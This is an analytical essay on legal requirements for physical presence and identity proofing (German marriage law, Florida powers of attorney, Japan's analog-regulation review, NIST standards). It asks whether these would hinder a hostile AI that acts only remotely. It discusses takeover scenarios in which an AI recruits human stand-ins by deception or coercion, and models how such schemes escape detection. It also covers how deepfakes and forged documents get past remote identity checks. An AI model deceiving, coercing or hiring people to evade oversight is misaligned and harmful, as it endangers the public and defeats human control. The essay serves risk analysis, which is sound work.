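# Legal requirements for physical presence, and whether they limit an AI that can only communicate

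## Which rules demand a body, and why they might hold back an AI

To marry in Germany, two people must each declare to a registrar that they want to marry the other. Section 1311 of the German Civil Code, in the English text of LawEuro's *Book 4. Family Law*, requires them to do this in person, in each other's presence and without conditions, so neither can send a signed letter or a friend with written authority instead. The registrar decides whether the ceremony needs an interpreter, according to *Civil wedding ceremony*, a guide for couples from the local authority Amt Mönchgut-Granitz.

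A presence requirement is a rule that an act counts only if someone is physically at a given place or before a given person. Legal systems and institutions attach such requirements to wills, deeds, court hearings, ballots and the opening of vaults, among other things, though some of these have moved partly online. An AI system that acts only by sending messages, money and instructions can't go to a registry office, so it must either find a human to go or do without. Some writers on AI risk think this would seriously limit what a hostile AI could do, and others think it barely matters.

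How much of an obstacle a rule presents depends first on whose presence it requires. The weakest kind requires anyone's presence, so any human will do. Named-person presence requires one particular human. Official's presence requires an officer who may refuse to go ahead. A single act can involve all three, as with a Florida power of attorney, a document by which one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to act in the principal's name. Under Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 709.2105*, the principal and two witnesses must sign, and the principal must then acknowledge the document, normally before a notary, an official who confirms a signer's identity and willingness and certifies the signature. If the principal physically can't sign, the notary may write the principal's name, but the principal still has to come before the notary.

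If anyone can satisfy a presence rule, an AI can pay a person to attend. If the rule requires a named person, the AI needs that person's cooperation or a convincing impostor. A rule that requires an official's presence is harder still to meet, because the AI doesn't choose the official and usually isn't paying them.

All three can become less strict if the law accepts a remote substitute for being there, such as a video call. Florida accepts one for the affidavit that an agent may swear to reassure a bank or buyer. The form, as printed in the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes*, has two boxes for the notary to choose from, "physical presence" and "online notarization".

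How often a rule requires presence also matters. In Germany, a couple must appear in person for each marriage. Many banks and government agencies instead check a person once, at enrolment, and then issue a credential, such as a password, card or cryptographic key, that works from anywhere. The enrolment check, called identity proofing, establishes that the applicant is the real person they claim to be. After that, the person no longer has to appear. One enrolled person can carry out thousands of transactions, and the system mostly can't tell whether that person or somebody else is using the credential. So a strict check made once may hinder a remote actor less than a lax check made every time.

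### What the rules are for

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known account of why the law requires formalities in his 1941 article "Consideration and Form". The article is about consideration, the common-law doctrine that courts will generally enforce a promise only if the promisor bargained for something in return. Fuller treated consideration as one formality among several, and his analysis also applies to signatures, seals and appearances. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of an American contracts casebook, lists three functions of a formality. It provides evidence that the agreement exists, it makes people pause, which checks rash promises, and it gives people who want to be legally bound a recognised way to do so. Fuller compared this last function, called channelling, to language, in which a speaker has to force "the raw material of meaning" into conventional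 patterns before anyone else can use it.

The casebook lists deterrence as a fourth function, meaning deterrence of impulsive promisors, though it is easy to assume the target is fraudsters. Marriage shows Fuller's three purposes at work: the registrar can later testify to what happened, the couple have had to get up and go there, and everybody knows that a declaration made in that room counts, unlike one made at dinner.

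None of these functions inherently requires a body, and the history of the wax seal shows how a formality can lose its meaning. Melvin Eisenberg, in a 1982 article that the casebook excerpts, described the early seal as a writing, a ritual of hot wax and an object that personified its owner. Over time the wax was replaced by a printed device or the initials "L.S.", which few signers noticed, let alone understood. By 1982, about two-thirds of American states had changed the rule that a seal makes a promise enforceable. In *In re Greene*, a New York bankruptcy case of 1930, a woman claimed $375,700 under a sealed agreement with her former lover. Judge Woolsey rejected the claim and remarked that the seal would have decided the case in her favour a hundred years earlier.

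Duncan Kennedy argues in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* (2000) that Fuller's article deserves its fame less for what it taught about form than for its method of explaining a legal rule by several considerations that have to be weighed against each other. That seems the right way to read presence requirements too. A legislature that wants proof and caution, but also wants to spare people a trip, can reweigh these aims whenever technology makes one of them easier or harder to achieve.

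Two further purposes, deterring fraud and putting somebody within reach of the law, matter more to the question of AI. A forger working remotely can try repeatedly with little effort, whereas someone who turns up in person has to spend time, show their face and risk being caught on the spot. As for the second purpose, Florida requires an agent under a power of attorney to be either a natural person aged at least 18 or a financial institution with trust powers, a place of business in the state and authority to conduct trust business there. This is probably so that there is someone to sue or arrest if the agent steals the money. The Florida Senate's *Florida Power of Attorney Act* has separate sections on the agent's liability and on judicial relief.

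Hiring a stand-in, a person who appears, signs or carries something for someone who stays away, lets an AI meet some of these purposes but not others. The stand-in fully satisfies the channelling function, since the form is valid whoever thought of it. Evidence survives in part, because witnesses and cameras record the stand-in but not the instructions. Caution doesn't help at all, because it protects signers from their own haste. Reach works only on the stand-in. A court can jail that person, which does nothing to the software that sent them, though it may well deter the next recruit.

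### Lee, Karnofsky and the factory permit

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, commented under an essay sceptical of AI catastrophe that physical obstacles would hinder an AI trying to build enough weaponry to overpower civilisation, even if it had a trillion dollars and the virtual labour of a million workers. He wrote that a large factory needs a permit nearly everywhere in the developed world, and that local authorities will "want to meet the CEO" and hear what the factory is for. In his view, workers would work out what they were building, some would tell the government, and the government would shut the project down. A deserted island would need ports and airports before it could have factories, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Scattered secret workshops might produce small arms, but a global war requires heavier equipment. Lee admitted that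 a superintelligent AI might think of something he couldn't.

Lee was answering Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had argued that AIs could defeat humanity without bodies and without being much cleverer than people. Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do whatever a human can do remotely from a computer. By his estimate, the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies could earn money by trading and research, and they could recruit human allies by deception, threats or sincere offers. The allies would rent the servers and buy the property. Because the property would belong to humans on paper, Karnofsky expects the authorities to find it hard to spot. A reader in Lee's thread made the similar point that people already earn money in remote jobs and can spend it on hiring others to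 act in cities they will never visit.

Lee's permit official can in effect require physical presence, even where no statute demands a meeting, because an official with discretion can decline to approve a project whose owner never appears. But the official wants to see a chief executive, and a company can appoint a human to that post. The obstacle then depends on whether that human knows what the factory is for, and whether the official can tell from an interview. Lee's second obstacle, the workforce, seems to me the stronger one, because it grows with the size of the project and appointing one front man doesn't remove it.

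The second obstacle, the workforce, is stronger because it grows with the size of the project and a single front man cannot remove it.

A quicker reply that circulates on forums is that if an AI couldn't change the world without a body, neither could a human dictator, who can't invade a country alone. *Memetic Judo #2*, a post collecting answers to the "no body" objection, credits this reply to Karl von Wendt. It rebuts the crude claim that power requires physical strength of one's own, but it leaves most of Lee's argument intact, because a dictator already has an army, a police force and the officials who issue the permits. The hard part is gaining that power from nothing. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) offers Hitler as a precedent for that earlier stage, describing how he used oratory and an understanding of people's prejudices to take over a continent. But Hitler spoke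 to crowds in person, so his example is less informative about persuasion by a speaker who never appears.

More recent work mostly agrees with Karnofsky that an AI without a body could still get physical tasks done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a robotic body would give an AI more options, but that it could have consequential influence without one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that hires people gains every physical capability they have. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) adds that the difficulty of recruiting accomplices used to limit the scale and speed of attacks, and that online marketplaces are weakening this limit.

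Lee has since conceded part of his argument. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published by the magazine Asterisk, he and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR debated when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. But Cotra also asked about a weaker milestone, in which people doing unskilled physical work wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people.

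Lee doubts that people would put up with being directed by an AI, and that a small number of them would be enough. Cotra had suggested a thousand. Lee thought tens of millions, because so many jobs are tied to places. If a mine in Chile needs a human for the last 1% of the work, that human has to be at the mine. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. The number matters to her because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough for a takeover. Both now accept that an AI could direct human bodies, but they disagree about how many it would need and whether those people would go along.

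### Who may lawfully stand in for whom

The law usually lets people act through others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as the relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Montana has had the general rule in statute since 1895. According to the Montana Legislature's *What acts agent may perform*, an agent may be authorised to do anything the principal might do, except acts that need the principal's personal attention. Wherever the code lets a person act, that person's agent may act too unless a contrary intention clearly appears, so a rule that requires the principal to be physically present has to make that clear.

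An agent can normally sell a house, sign a lease, run a bank account or negotiate a contract for a principal who is asleep on another continent. The exceptions are fairly few. In Florida, as FindLaw reproduces the statute, an agent may not:

- perform a contract that calls for the principal's personal services
- swear an affidavit about what the principal personally knows
- vote for the principal in a public election
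- make or revoke the principal's will
- exercise powers that the principal holds as somebody else's trustee

Britain's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions for people who can't make their own, gives nobody the power to consent on their behalf to marriage, sexual relations or placing a child for adoption. Under section 29, it also gives nobody the power to vote on their behalf in elections or referendums. An older American textbook, Chest of Books' *Appointment Of Agent For Illegal Purposes*, explains that public policy also forbids officials to delegate the duties they were chosen to perform.

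Most of these acts concern the person's own life, conscience or testimony, and an AI in Lee's scenario wouldn't need them. Buying land, leasing a warehouse, hiring staff and applying for a permit can all be delegated. Voting and holding public office are the exceptions that would matter to anyone seeking power, and the law is strictest about them.

Delegation has limits that affect AI in particular. Agency is a relationship between persons, and software has no legal personality, so an AI can't be anybody's principal. A worker who takes instructions from an AI is legally the agent of the human or company behind it, or of no one. A power of attorney also has to start with a real principal who signs before witnesses and a notary, though, as with enrolment, that one appearance allows any number of later acts. Delegation doesn't excuse crime either. According to the textbook, an appointment for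 an illegal purpose is void, and everyone involved in the crime is a principal in it, so a stand-in who realises what is going on has a strong reason to leave or to tell someone.

### A simple model of friction

Lee's point about suspicious workers lends itself to arithmetic. Suppose each appearance by a stand-in has a probability $p$ of exposing the scheme, whether because the stand-in reports it or because the clerk across the counter does, and suppose the appearances are independent. The chance that one appearance passes unnoticed is $1-p$, and the chance that all $n$ do is

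$$(1-p)^n$$

| Chance of exposure per appearance | 10 appearances | 100 appearances | 500 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost nil |

Each cell gives the probability that the scheme is still hidden. If each appearance carries a 1% risk of detection, the scheme is more likely than not to have been discovered by the 69th. A risk that is small for one errand becomes close to certain over a large project, which fits Lee's intuition. Enrolment and delegation matter so much because $n$ counts appearances rather than acts, and one person who enrols once, or one agent with a valid power of attorney, can replace hundreds of visits.

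Nobody has measured $p$, which is the product of several probabilities. In Lee's story, the worker grows suspicious and reports it, and then the government acts. If those steps had probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50%, $p$ would be 1%, and halving any of them would halve it. The chance of suspicion probably varies most with the task. Another reader in Lee's thread observed that warehouse staff already take items off shelves and pack them at a machine's direction, and would not know if the orders came from a rogue AI. People whose task looks like ordinary work have little to report, but five hundred people assembling weapons in one building would all see the weapons.

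The independence assumption fails in several ways, and they don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. Suppose there is an even chance that a scheme looks innocent to everyone, making $p$ zero, and an even chance that it looks odd, making $p$ 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of staying hidden through 500 appearances is now about 50% instead of 0.7%. Whenever the appearances share a cause of success or failure, the simple formula overstates the chance that at least one goes wrong. Using the same person repeatedly has a similar effect, since someone who asked no questions on the first nine errands probably won't on the tenth.

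Investigators who catch one stand-in, however, can follow the payments and messages to others, and a warning from one office to the rest raises $p$ for every later visit. A single failure can therefore set the AI back by far more than one appearance. The setback can also be smaller, if the authorities arrest the stand-in and never look for whoever gave the orders.

The model applies only to what has to stay secret. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. They do so openly and for wages, so even if they became suspicious, they would have no secret to expose. An AI that could pursue its ends through work that people regard as legitimate would face an $n$ much smaller than its workforce.

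## Japan's review of laws that required attendance, paper and inspection

An AI that can only communicate needs fewer people to act for it if the law stops requiring people to attend in person. Japan is a useful test of how far a government can go in removing such requirements, because it has searched all its national law for them and counted them. It calls them analog regulations, meaning rules that assume someone will check a thing by eye, attend a course in a classroom or post a certificate on a wall. According to the Digital Agency's *Review of analog regulations Initiatives by Local Governments*, the review is a response to expected labour shortages. The agency, which runs the review, expects a shrinking and ageing population to leave every industry short of workers, and it wants technology to take over some of the work.

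### What the reviewers searched for

The government set up a digital reform council in November 2021. By June 2022 the council had a plan to check more than 40,000 laws, orders and official notices for seven kinds of rule, which the Digital Agency defines in *アナログ規制の見直しに係る取組の概要について* (2024), a set of slides on the project's history. The search also covered rules requiring people to submit data on floppy disks or other specified media. The counts in the table are for 30 September 2025 and come from the agency's later progress report, *アナログ規制見直しに関する取組の進捗状況等について* (2025).

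| Category | What the rule requires | Found | To change | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by eye | Someone goes to the place and looks | 3,546 | 1,998 | 1,976 |
| On-site audit | Someone goes and checks documents or buildings against a standard | 161 | 141 | 141 |
| Periodic inspection | Someone checks or measures at fixed intervals | 1,495 | 1,173 | 1,162 |
| Stationing or exclusive duty | A person stays on site, or holds no other post | 1,371 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
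| In-person training | Trainees attend a course face to face | 627 | 597 | 585 |
| Posting on paper | A notice or certificate hangs in a set place | 1,119 | 865 | 780 |
| Visiting to read records | People go to an office to see public information | 1,748 | 1,291 | 1,280 |
| Floppy disks and similar media | Applicants hand over data on a named medium | 2,095 | 1,034 | 1,034 |
| Other requests from business | Various | 43 | 43 | 39 |
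| Total | | 12,205 | 8,162 | 8,017 |

Ministries had changed about 98% of the provisions they meant to change, leaving 145. The agency published another follow-up in August 2026 and stopped updating its *Review of analog regulations Status Dashboard* that September, so fewer probably remain now.

The total overstates how many rules required physical presence, because about a quarter of the provisions concern paper notices or storage media. Some of the 4,043 provisions that the agency marked as needing no change already allowed digital methods, so not all of them are rules that it decided to keep.

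The stationing rules are the closest to named-person presence, since the person who must stay on site is the one who holds the post. The exclusive-duty rules in the same category stop one person from holding that post at several sites. If these are relaxed, one willing human can cover sites that used to need several, which matters to a remote actor for the same reason enrolment does.

None of the seven categories covers appearing before a registrar, a judge or a notary. The agency tracks applications to government offices under a separate roadmap. Japan's figures therefore cover inspection, supervision, training and access to records, and give little information about the ceremonies of private law.

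### How ministries changed 8,000 rules

The reviewers sorted provisions into phases. Phase 1 provisions require a person or paper, Phase 2 provisions allow digital means, and Phase 3 provisions make digital means the default. By December 2022 the council had set a target phase and a deadline for each of 9,669 provisions in laws and orders. Provisions in notices followed in 2023.

Most of the changes needed no new statute. A ministry could amend its own order, or issue a notice explaining that the existing wording allowed a camera or a video call. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed one omnibus act in June 2023, mainly on paper notices and floppy disks.

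An agency official named Kawano explained the lack of resistance at a committee meeting in December 2025 (Digital Agency, *第９回 デジタル関係制度改革検討会 議事録等*, 2025). Kawano said the people who drafted the old rules had to send a human because no technology at the time could inspect things, and that they hadn't set out to write analog regulations. Kawano added that ministries today have hardly any wish to create new rules of this kind.

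Safety rules were harder to review because ministries said they didn't know whether a substitute existed or was safe. The agency obtained about ¥4.5 billion to investigate and ran 32 trials. Of the 1,043 provisions that called for this kind of checking, ministries took on 586 themselves. They concluded that the technology was not an adequate substitute for 94 of those, 79 of which were the Environment Ministry's.

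### Two rules before and after

A national standard for home-visit care required the manager of each care office to be stationed there. In September 2023 the Health Ministry told offices that managers may telework as long as this doesn't interfere with managing the office. The ministry named no particular technology, so a laptop and a telephone may be enough. Each office still needs a manager, who remains responsible for how it runs.

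The second example is an ordinance on disability services in Koriyama, a city in northern Japan. It covers providers who support people living independently. The old text required a provider to visit each user's home roughly once a week or more, to learn about the person's physical and mental state, surroundings and daily life, and to give whatever help was needed. The new text requires the provider to do this "regularly", either by visiting or by videophone. The provider is still responsible for finding out and helping, and is still to blame if someone's condition worsens unnoticed.

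The amendment added video calls and also removed the weekly minimum. The city says this makes contact quicker and better timed, which is plausible, but a visitor can notice things that a user wouldn't point a camera at, such as an empty fridge.

In both cases the law changed where a person had to be but still held a human responsible. Japan has now begun to consider whether the human is necessary. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced an overhaul of rules across ministries that would take the use of AI as its premise, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *規制改革推進会議* (2026). The news site 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026) reported that an expert panel first met on 24 November. The panel's two main questions are how far AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed people, and who is responsible for contracts that AI agents make, such as an order that goes over budget.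 The government wants a basic approach by the end of the year.

### Seals and signatures

A hanko, or seal, is a small carved stamp that people in Japan use in place of a signature. Anyone holding the stamp can press it, so a rule requiring one never strictly required its owner to be present. But the rule did require paper documents, and during the 2020 pandemic some office workers travelled in mainly to stamp them. In November 2020 Taro Kono, then minister for administrative reform, announced that ministries would drop the seal from all but 83 of roughly 15,000 procedures. In 2021 the Diet amended 48 laws to remove requirements for seals and paper. The procedures that kept the seal mostly involve registered seals, whose imprints an office can compare with those on file. An ordinary stamp from a stationer's shop is weak evidence of who used it, so the government lost little evidence by dropping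 the requirement.

Removing a seal requirement doesn't by itself put a procedure online. The analog-regulation review included two mutual-aid schemes for small businesses because business groups had asked for change. The government scheduled the end of the schemes' seal requirements for mid-2023 and fully online procedures for mid-2025.

Mayors used to sign each new local ordinance by hand, but the Internal Affairs Ministry and the Digital Agency now publicise electronic signing as an alternative. Anyone with the mayor's credential can sign electronically, without the mayor or a forger having to write the signature by hand.

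### What stayed

Since autumn 2022 the Digital Agency has also screened every government bill before it reaches the Diet. Over six sessions it checked 224 bills, found 361 provisions that might require a person or paper, and accepted that eight of them could not be made digital. The seven from 2024 and 2025 all concern on-site inspections, where the people being inspected might evade the check or destroy evidence. Kawano explained that officials sometimes have to go in and obtain the actual objects.

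This is the strongest form of an official's presence, and the kind relevant to Timothy B. Lee's argument about a suspicious factory. If an inspector can walk through the building, an AI can't satisfy the inspector by sending a front man to a meeting.

Other inspections have become less physical. Building inspectors may now check work remotely at the intermediate and completion stages, and the Environment Ministry promotes webcams so that fewer people need to visit industrial-waste sites to inspect them. Changes like these help a remote actor because fewer officials are on site who might notice something, which lowers $p$, the chance of exposure per appearance in the simple model of friction. This benefit is separate from any change in how easily the actor can find stand-ins. However, $p$ could rise if a camera runs all day where an inspector used to come once a year.

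### How fast, and how much changed in practice

By the agency's own figures, Japan moved quickly. Ministries had changed 1,012 provisions by March 2023 and 7,835 by the follow-up for June 2024, a deadline the government had brought forward by a year. More than half of those changes came in the last six months of that period. Ministries changed only 182 more provisions in the year to September 2025. Of the 145 still outstanding, 85 concerned paper notices, the category that most often needed an act of parliament.

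But a completed review could change very little. The Digital Agency's *デジタル原則を踏まえたアナログ規制の見直しに係る工程表のフォローアップ* (2024) lists a provision in the law against flying drones near important facilities. The police counted it as finished because the agency and the Transport Ministry had treated a related aviation rule as finished without issuing any notice. A follow-up by the Digital Agency (2024) also lists a 1948 notice that required prefectures to visit dietitian schools before passing on their applications. Nobody was making the visits, so the responsible ministry repealed the notice. For late-night entertainment venues, the Digital Agency (2024) recorded a review as complete when the police said that webcams could be used alongside human patrols, which remain in place.

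The national government also can't order towns to rewrite their own ordinances. Thirteen local governments in a pilot found 2,871 relevant provisions, an average of more than 200 each. 日本時事新聞's *自治体のアナログ規制見直し、着手済みは34％* (2026) reported that 615 of Japan's 1,788 local governments (34%) had started or finished a review by 31 March 2026, up from 23% a year earlier. Only 56 had finished, and 908 had no plans. Larger governments were further along. All 47 prefectures had begun, while 540 of the 926 towns and villages were undecided. Towns and villages are losing people fastest, so the staff shortage that motivates the reform probably also slows it down.

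There is little evidence on how the changes are used in practice. Oita prefecture moved all its subsidy interviews with 27 local business associations online, so the associations no longer had to travel. But businesses told the agency that they didn't know how they were allowed to change their daily work or which products to buy, and local governments complained that the departments concerned hadn't always heard about the national changes. Masakazu Masujima, a lawyer on the committee, had heard from suppliers that the technology often wasn't accurate enough and that users ended up doing part of the job the old way.

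Keiko Ogawa, another member, asked for figures on what the reform had achieved, such as the share of procedures that had gone digital. Kawano agreed that the agency should publish more, but said the effects of changing rules are hard to separate from those of other projects, such as the national identity card. The official count is of provisions, so it doesn't show how many journeys people have stopped making.

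Low uptake of remote options would hinder an AI less than it hinders the Digital Agency's plans, because an AI would use them wherever they existed. But the other party would also have to be able to deal with it remotely. If a town's ordinance permits video calls but its staff have no equipment or procedure for taking them, the town will still ask people to come in.

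## Proving identity in person: the US federal standard

Proving identity requires one particular person, unlike many of the tasks that Japan moved online, which any competent person could do. Some of the most detailed public rules for it come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63A-4; Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) replaced NIST's 2017 rules on identity proofing in July 2025. It is written for federal agencies and the firms that check identities for them, though any other organisation may adopt it.

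### Three steps and three levels

NIST divides identity proofing into three steps. In resolution, the provider (the organisation doing the check) collects enough documents and personal details to single out one person among those it serves. In validation, it checks that the documents are genuine and that the name, birth date and government number match a reliable source, such as the office that issues driving licences. In verification, it checks that the documents belong to the applicant. An applicant who passes gets an account and a way to log in. The provider also writes to a confirmed address so that someone who never applied can object.

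Only the verification step involves the applicant's body, and at the lower levels NIST accepts other methods. An applicant can return a code the provider mailed to their home, log in to an existing account or report the amount of a tiny payment they received. Answering questions about one's past, such as an old address, doesn't count.

The check can happen remotely on the applicant's own device, or on site at a place and on equipment that the provider controls. Either can be done with or without an agent of the provider, which gives four types of proofing: an automated phone app (remote unattended), a video call with an agent (remote attended), an unstaffed kiosk (on-site unattended) and a supervised session (on-site attended).

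NIST also sorts evidence by strength. A bank account or a student card is "fair" evidence, and a physical driving licence is "strong". "Superior" evidence carries the issuer's digital signature, as the chip in a modern passport does.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofing types | All four | All four | On-site attended only |
| Evidence | One piece of any strength | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Same as level 2 |
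| Biometric sample | Optional | Optional | Provider must collect and keep one |
| First login device | Can be set up remotely | Can be set up remotely | Applicant gets it in a supervised session on site |
| Main threats | Automated mass enrolment | Targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents | Advanced forgery and deception, later denial |

A person can therefore reach level 2 without leaving home. Level 3 requires a visit, but the agent can attend by video through a kiosk, as long as the provider controls the kiosk, protects it from tampering and has the agent watch the whole session. The visit therefore mainly ensures that the applicant can't tamper with the camera and fingerprint reader.

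### Deepfakes and injected video

An attacker can fool a remote face check in two ways. In a presentation attack, they hold a photograph, screen or mask up to the camera. In an injection attack, they bypass the camera and feed false video into the software. Either attack can use a deepfake, which is computer-generated media that passes for a real person.

Earlier rules concentrated on presentation attacks. NIST lists controls against injection and forged media among the main additions in the new version. Providers that check people remotely must now look for signs that the video doesn't come from a real camera, and must analyse everything an applicant submits for signs of manipulation. On video calls, agents must ask for unpredictable movements, and they need training to notice delays, poor synchronisation and odd skin tones. NIST recommends, but doesn't require, that the capturing device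 authenticate itself cryptographically.

Temoshok and colleagues write that every type of remote proofing is vulnerable in some way, including video calls with a trained agent, and that the available defences can't cover every case.

The guidelines also limit error rates. Automated document checkers may accept up to 10% of forged documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. Face matching may wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons. Fewer than 7% of presentation attacks by impostors may succeed.

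If the document and face checks failed independently, an impostor would pass both about 0.7% of the time ($0.1 \times 0.07$) at a provider that only just met the limits. At that rate, a hundred attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. The estimate is crude because skilled forgers succeed more often than average, while providers also compare details with official records and look for repeated attempts from one device.

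### How often remote checks fail

Most published success rates come from companies that sell these checks. The best independent evidence is from the US Department of Homeland Security, which has run two rounds of tests at a laboratory in Maryland.

In the first round, the department tested 12 document-checking systems on 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes. It never released the detailed results, but it advised buyers to choose systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST adopted that figure, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

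In the second round, in 2025, five of seven document checkers accepted more forgeries than the department's limit allowed, as Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported. One of them rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. The best accepted 0.88% of forgeries, and another well-known product accepted 13.79%, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. A government forensic laboratory helped supply the forgeries, so they may have been better than an ordinary criminal's.

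Face matching did much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test of 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that ten systems met all the minimum requirements and five met stricter goals. But on the median system, impostors who resembled their targets in characteristics such as age and sex produced 11 times as many false matches, and only seven systems handled such impostors acceptably. One of the stronger vendors counted 50 false matches in 250,000 of these comparisons, so a thief who relies on a vague resemblance will usually fail.

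Liveness checks, which test whether a living person is in front of the camera, varied widely in accuracy. In the first round, with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks, the median system made errors on 2% of printouts and screens and the worst on 88%. Biometric Update also reported that systems asking users to perform an action rejected 20% of genuine users aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults. In the second round, the best of 18 systems stopped every attack but rejected 6% of genuine users.

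These liveness tests cover things shown to a camera. There is much less independent evidence on injected video. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested a system of their own that combined a deepfake detector with random requests to move. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which freely available software replaced their face with someone else's in real time. The system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and refused four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

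The random requests clearly helped the detector separate fakes from real faces. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.878 while people sat still to 0.988 once they moved. Not every kind of movement helped, and one made detection harder against one of the two programs. Attacks also took about a second longer to satisfy the system, though part of that was processing delay.

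The sample is tiny, so the 95% confidence interval for two successes in 72 is about 0.3% to 10%, and it should be wider because the same six people made every recording. The volunteers were also not professional fraudsters who could practise against the system for weeks. In a commercial test, one vendor's product blocked every injection attempt and refused no genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*, but the vendor announced that result itself.

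Evidence on forged documents is also mixed. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) tested open-source image generators and found that their documents look convincing at first glance but fail forensic inspection because they don't reproduce the physical texture of a real card. This protects a checker who can see the texture, but a poor phone photograph may hide it. Even so, one underground seller pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026).

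### From one visit to many uses

Suppose a woman goes once to a government office, where an official examines her papers and photographs her. She receives an identity card and a signed digital version of it on her phone. She later applies to an identity provider from home. At level 2 one piece of superior evidence, such as this digital credential, is enough. She can prove it is hers by unlocking it, for instance with a PIN, and sending a signed set of her details. The provider checks the signature against the issuer's public key and doesn't need to see her face.

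She now has an account, and agencies and companies that trust the provider can rely on it to confirm who she is. Even if a hundred of them do, she has made only one trip, so $n$ in the model of friction is 1. Estonia's identity card also lets people enrol once and use the card for many later acts, including voting.

NIST relies on that original visit. Evidence counts as superior only if its issuer confirmed the person's physical existence at an attended enrolment. NIST's definition of "attended" can include a video call, so the person may not always have had to travel. Fair evidence has no such condition. A bank account counts as fair, and the bank may have opened it after a selfie check. If the bank was fooled, the account can help an impostor pass the next check, although at level 2 they would also need stronger evidence.

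After that one trip, whoever controls the phone and the PIN can use the account. Providers must suspend an account if they learn that someone has compromised it or that the holder has died. NIST doesn't require people to come back periodically to show that they still hold their own credentials, even at level 3.

### Banks, benefits, passports and the European wallet

Banks adopted remote enrolment well before the new guidelines. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO has let people join by phone since 2015. At first it asked for a selfie, photographs of an identity document and a payment of one cent, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*.

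The weakness of this arrangement became public this year, when Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reported that a man had opened 46 ABN AMRO accounts in other people's names, using their identity documents and doctored images of his own face. He had tricked some of the owners into sending him their documents. Nobody has published how many applications failed, so his success rate is unknown.

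The discovery resembles the chain of exposure in the friction model. According to iProov (2026), a company that sells face checks, bank staff noticed a male-looking selfie on an application with a woman's document and investigated, uncovering the rest. Border police later found bank cards for several accounts in his car, and security cameras had filmed him depositing large sums of cash. An Amsterdam court convicted him in June 2026. An AI moving only electronic money would not need a cash machine, but the bank would still scrutinize it later. DNB, the Dutch central bank, describes banks as gatekeepers that must keep monitoring customers after admitting them and report unusual transactions.

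First-time passport applicants in the United States generally have to appear before an official, but many adults can renew by post or, since 2024, online. Renewal relies on the identity that the first application established.

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, tried to move in the other direction on 18 March 2025, when it announced that it would stop verifying identity by telephone. Applicants would need an online account or an office visit, according to TheTaxBook's *SSA Updates its No Phone Policy* (2025). Eight days later, after complaints from the public and Congress, the agency exempted disability insurance, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income, as explained in its *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025). On 12 April it dropped the rest of the plan and said people could make every type of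 claim by telephone from 14 April, according to TheTaxBook's *SSA Gets Rid of its No Phone Policy*.

Distance was a large part of the objection. NHPR's *Trump administration changes course on in-person requirements for Social Security* (2025) reported one analysis's estimate that the requirement would have meant a 45-mile trip for about six million older people. A White House official instead attributed the reversal to new technology that could check every telephone claim for fraud. People whose claims looked abnormal would still have to come in.

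Even in its original form, the plan would have done little to stop a capable remote impostor, because it exempted anyone with an online account. Only people without one would have had to travel, and many of them were presumably old, ill or bad with computers. Requiring a visit only after a warning sign is easier for honest claimants, but it won't affect an impostor whose claim looks ordinary.

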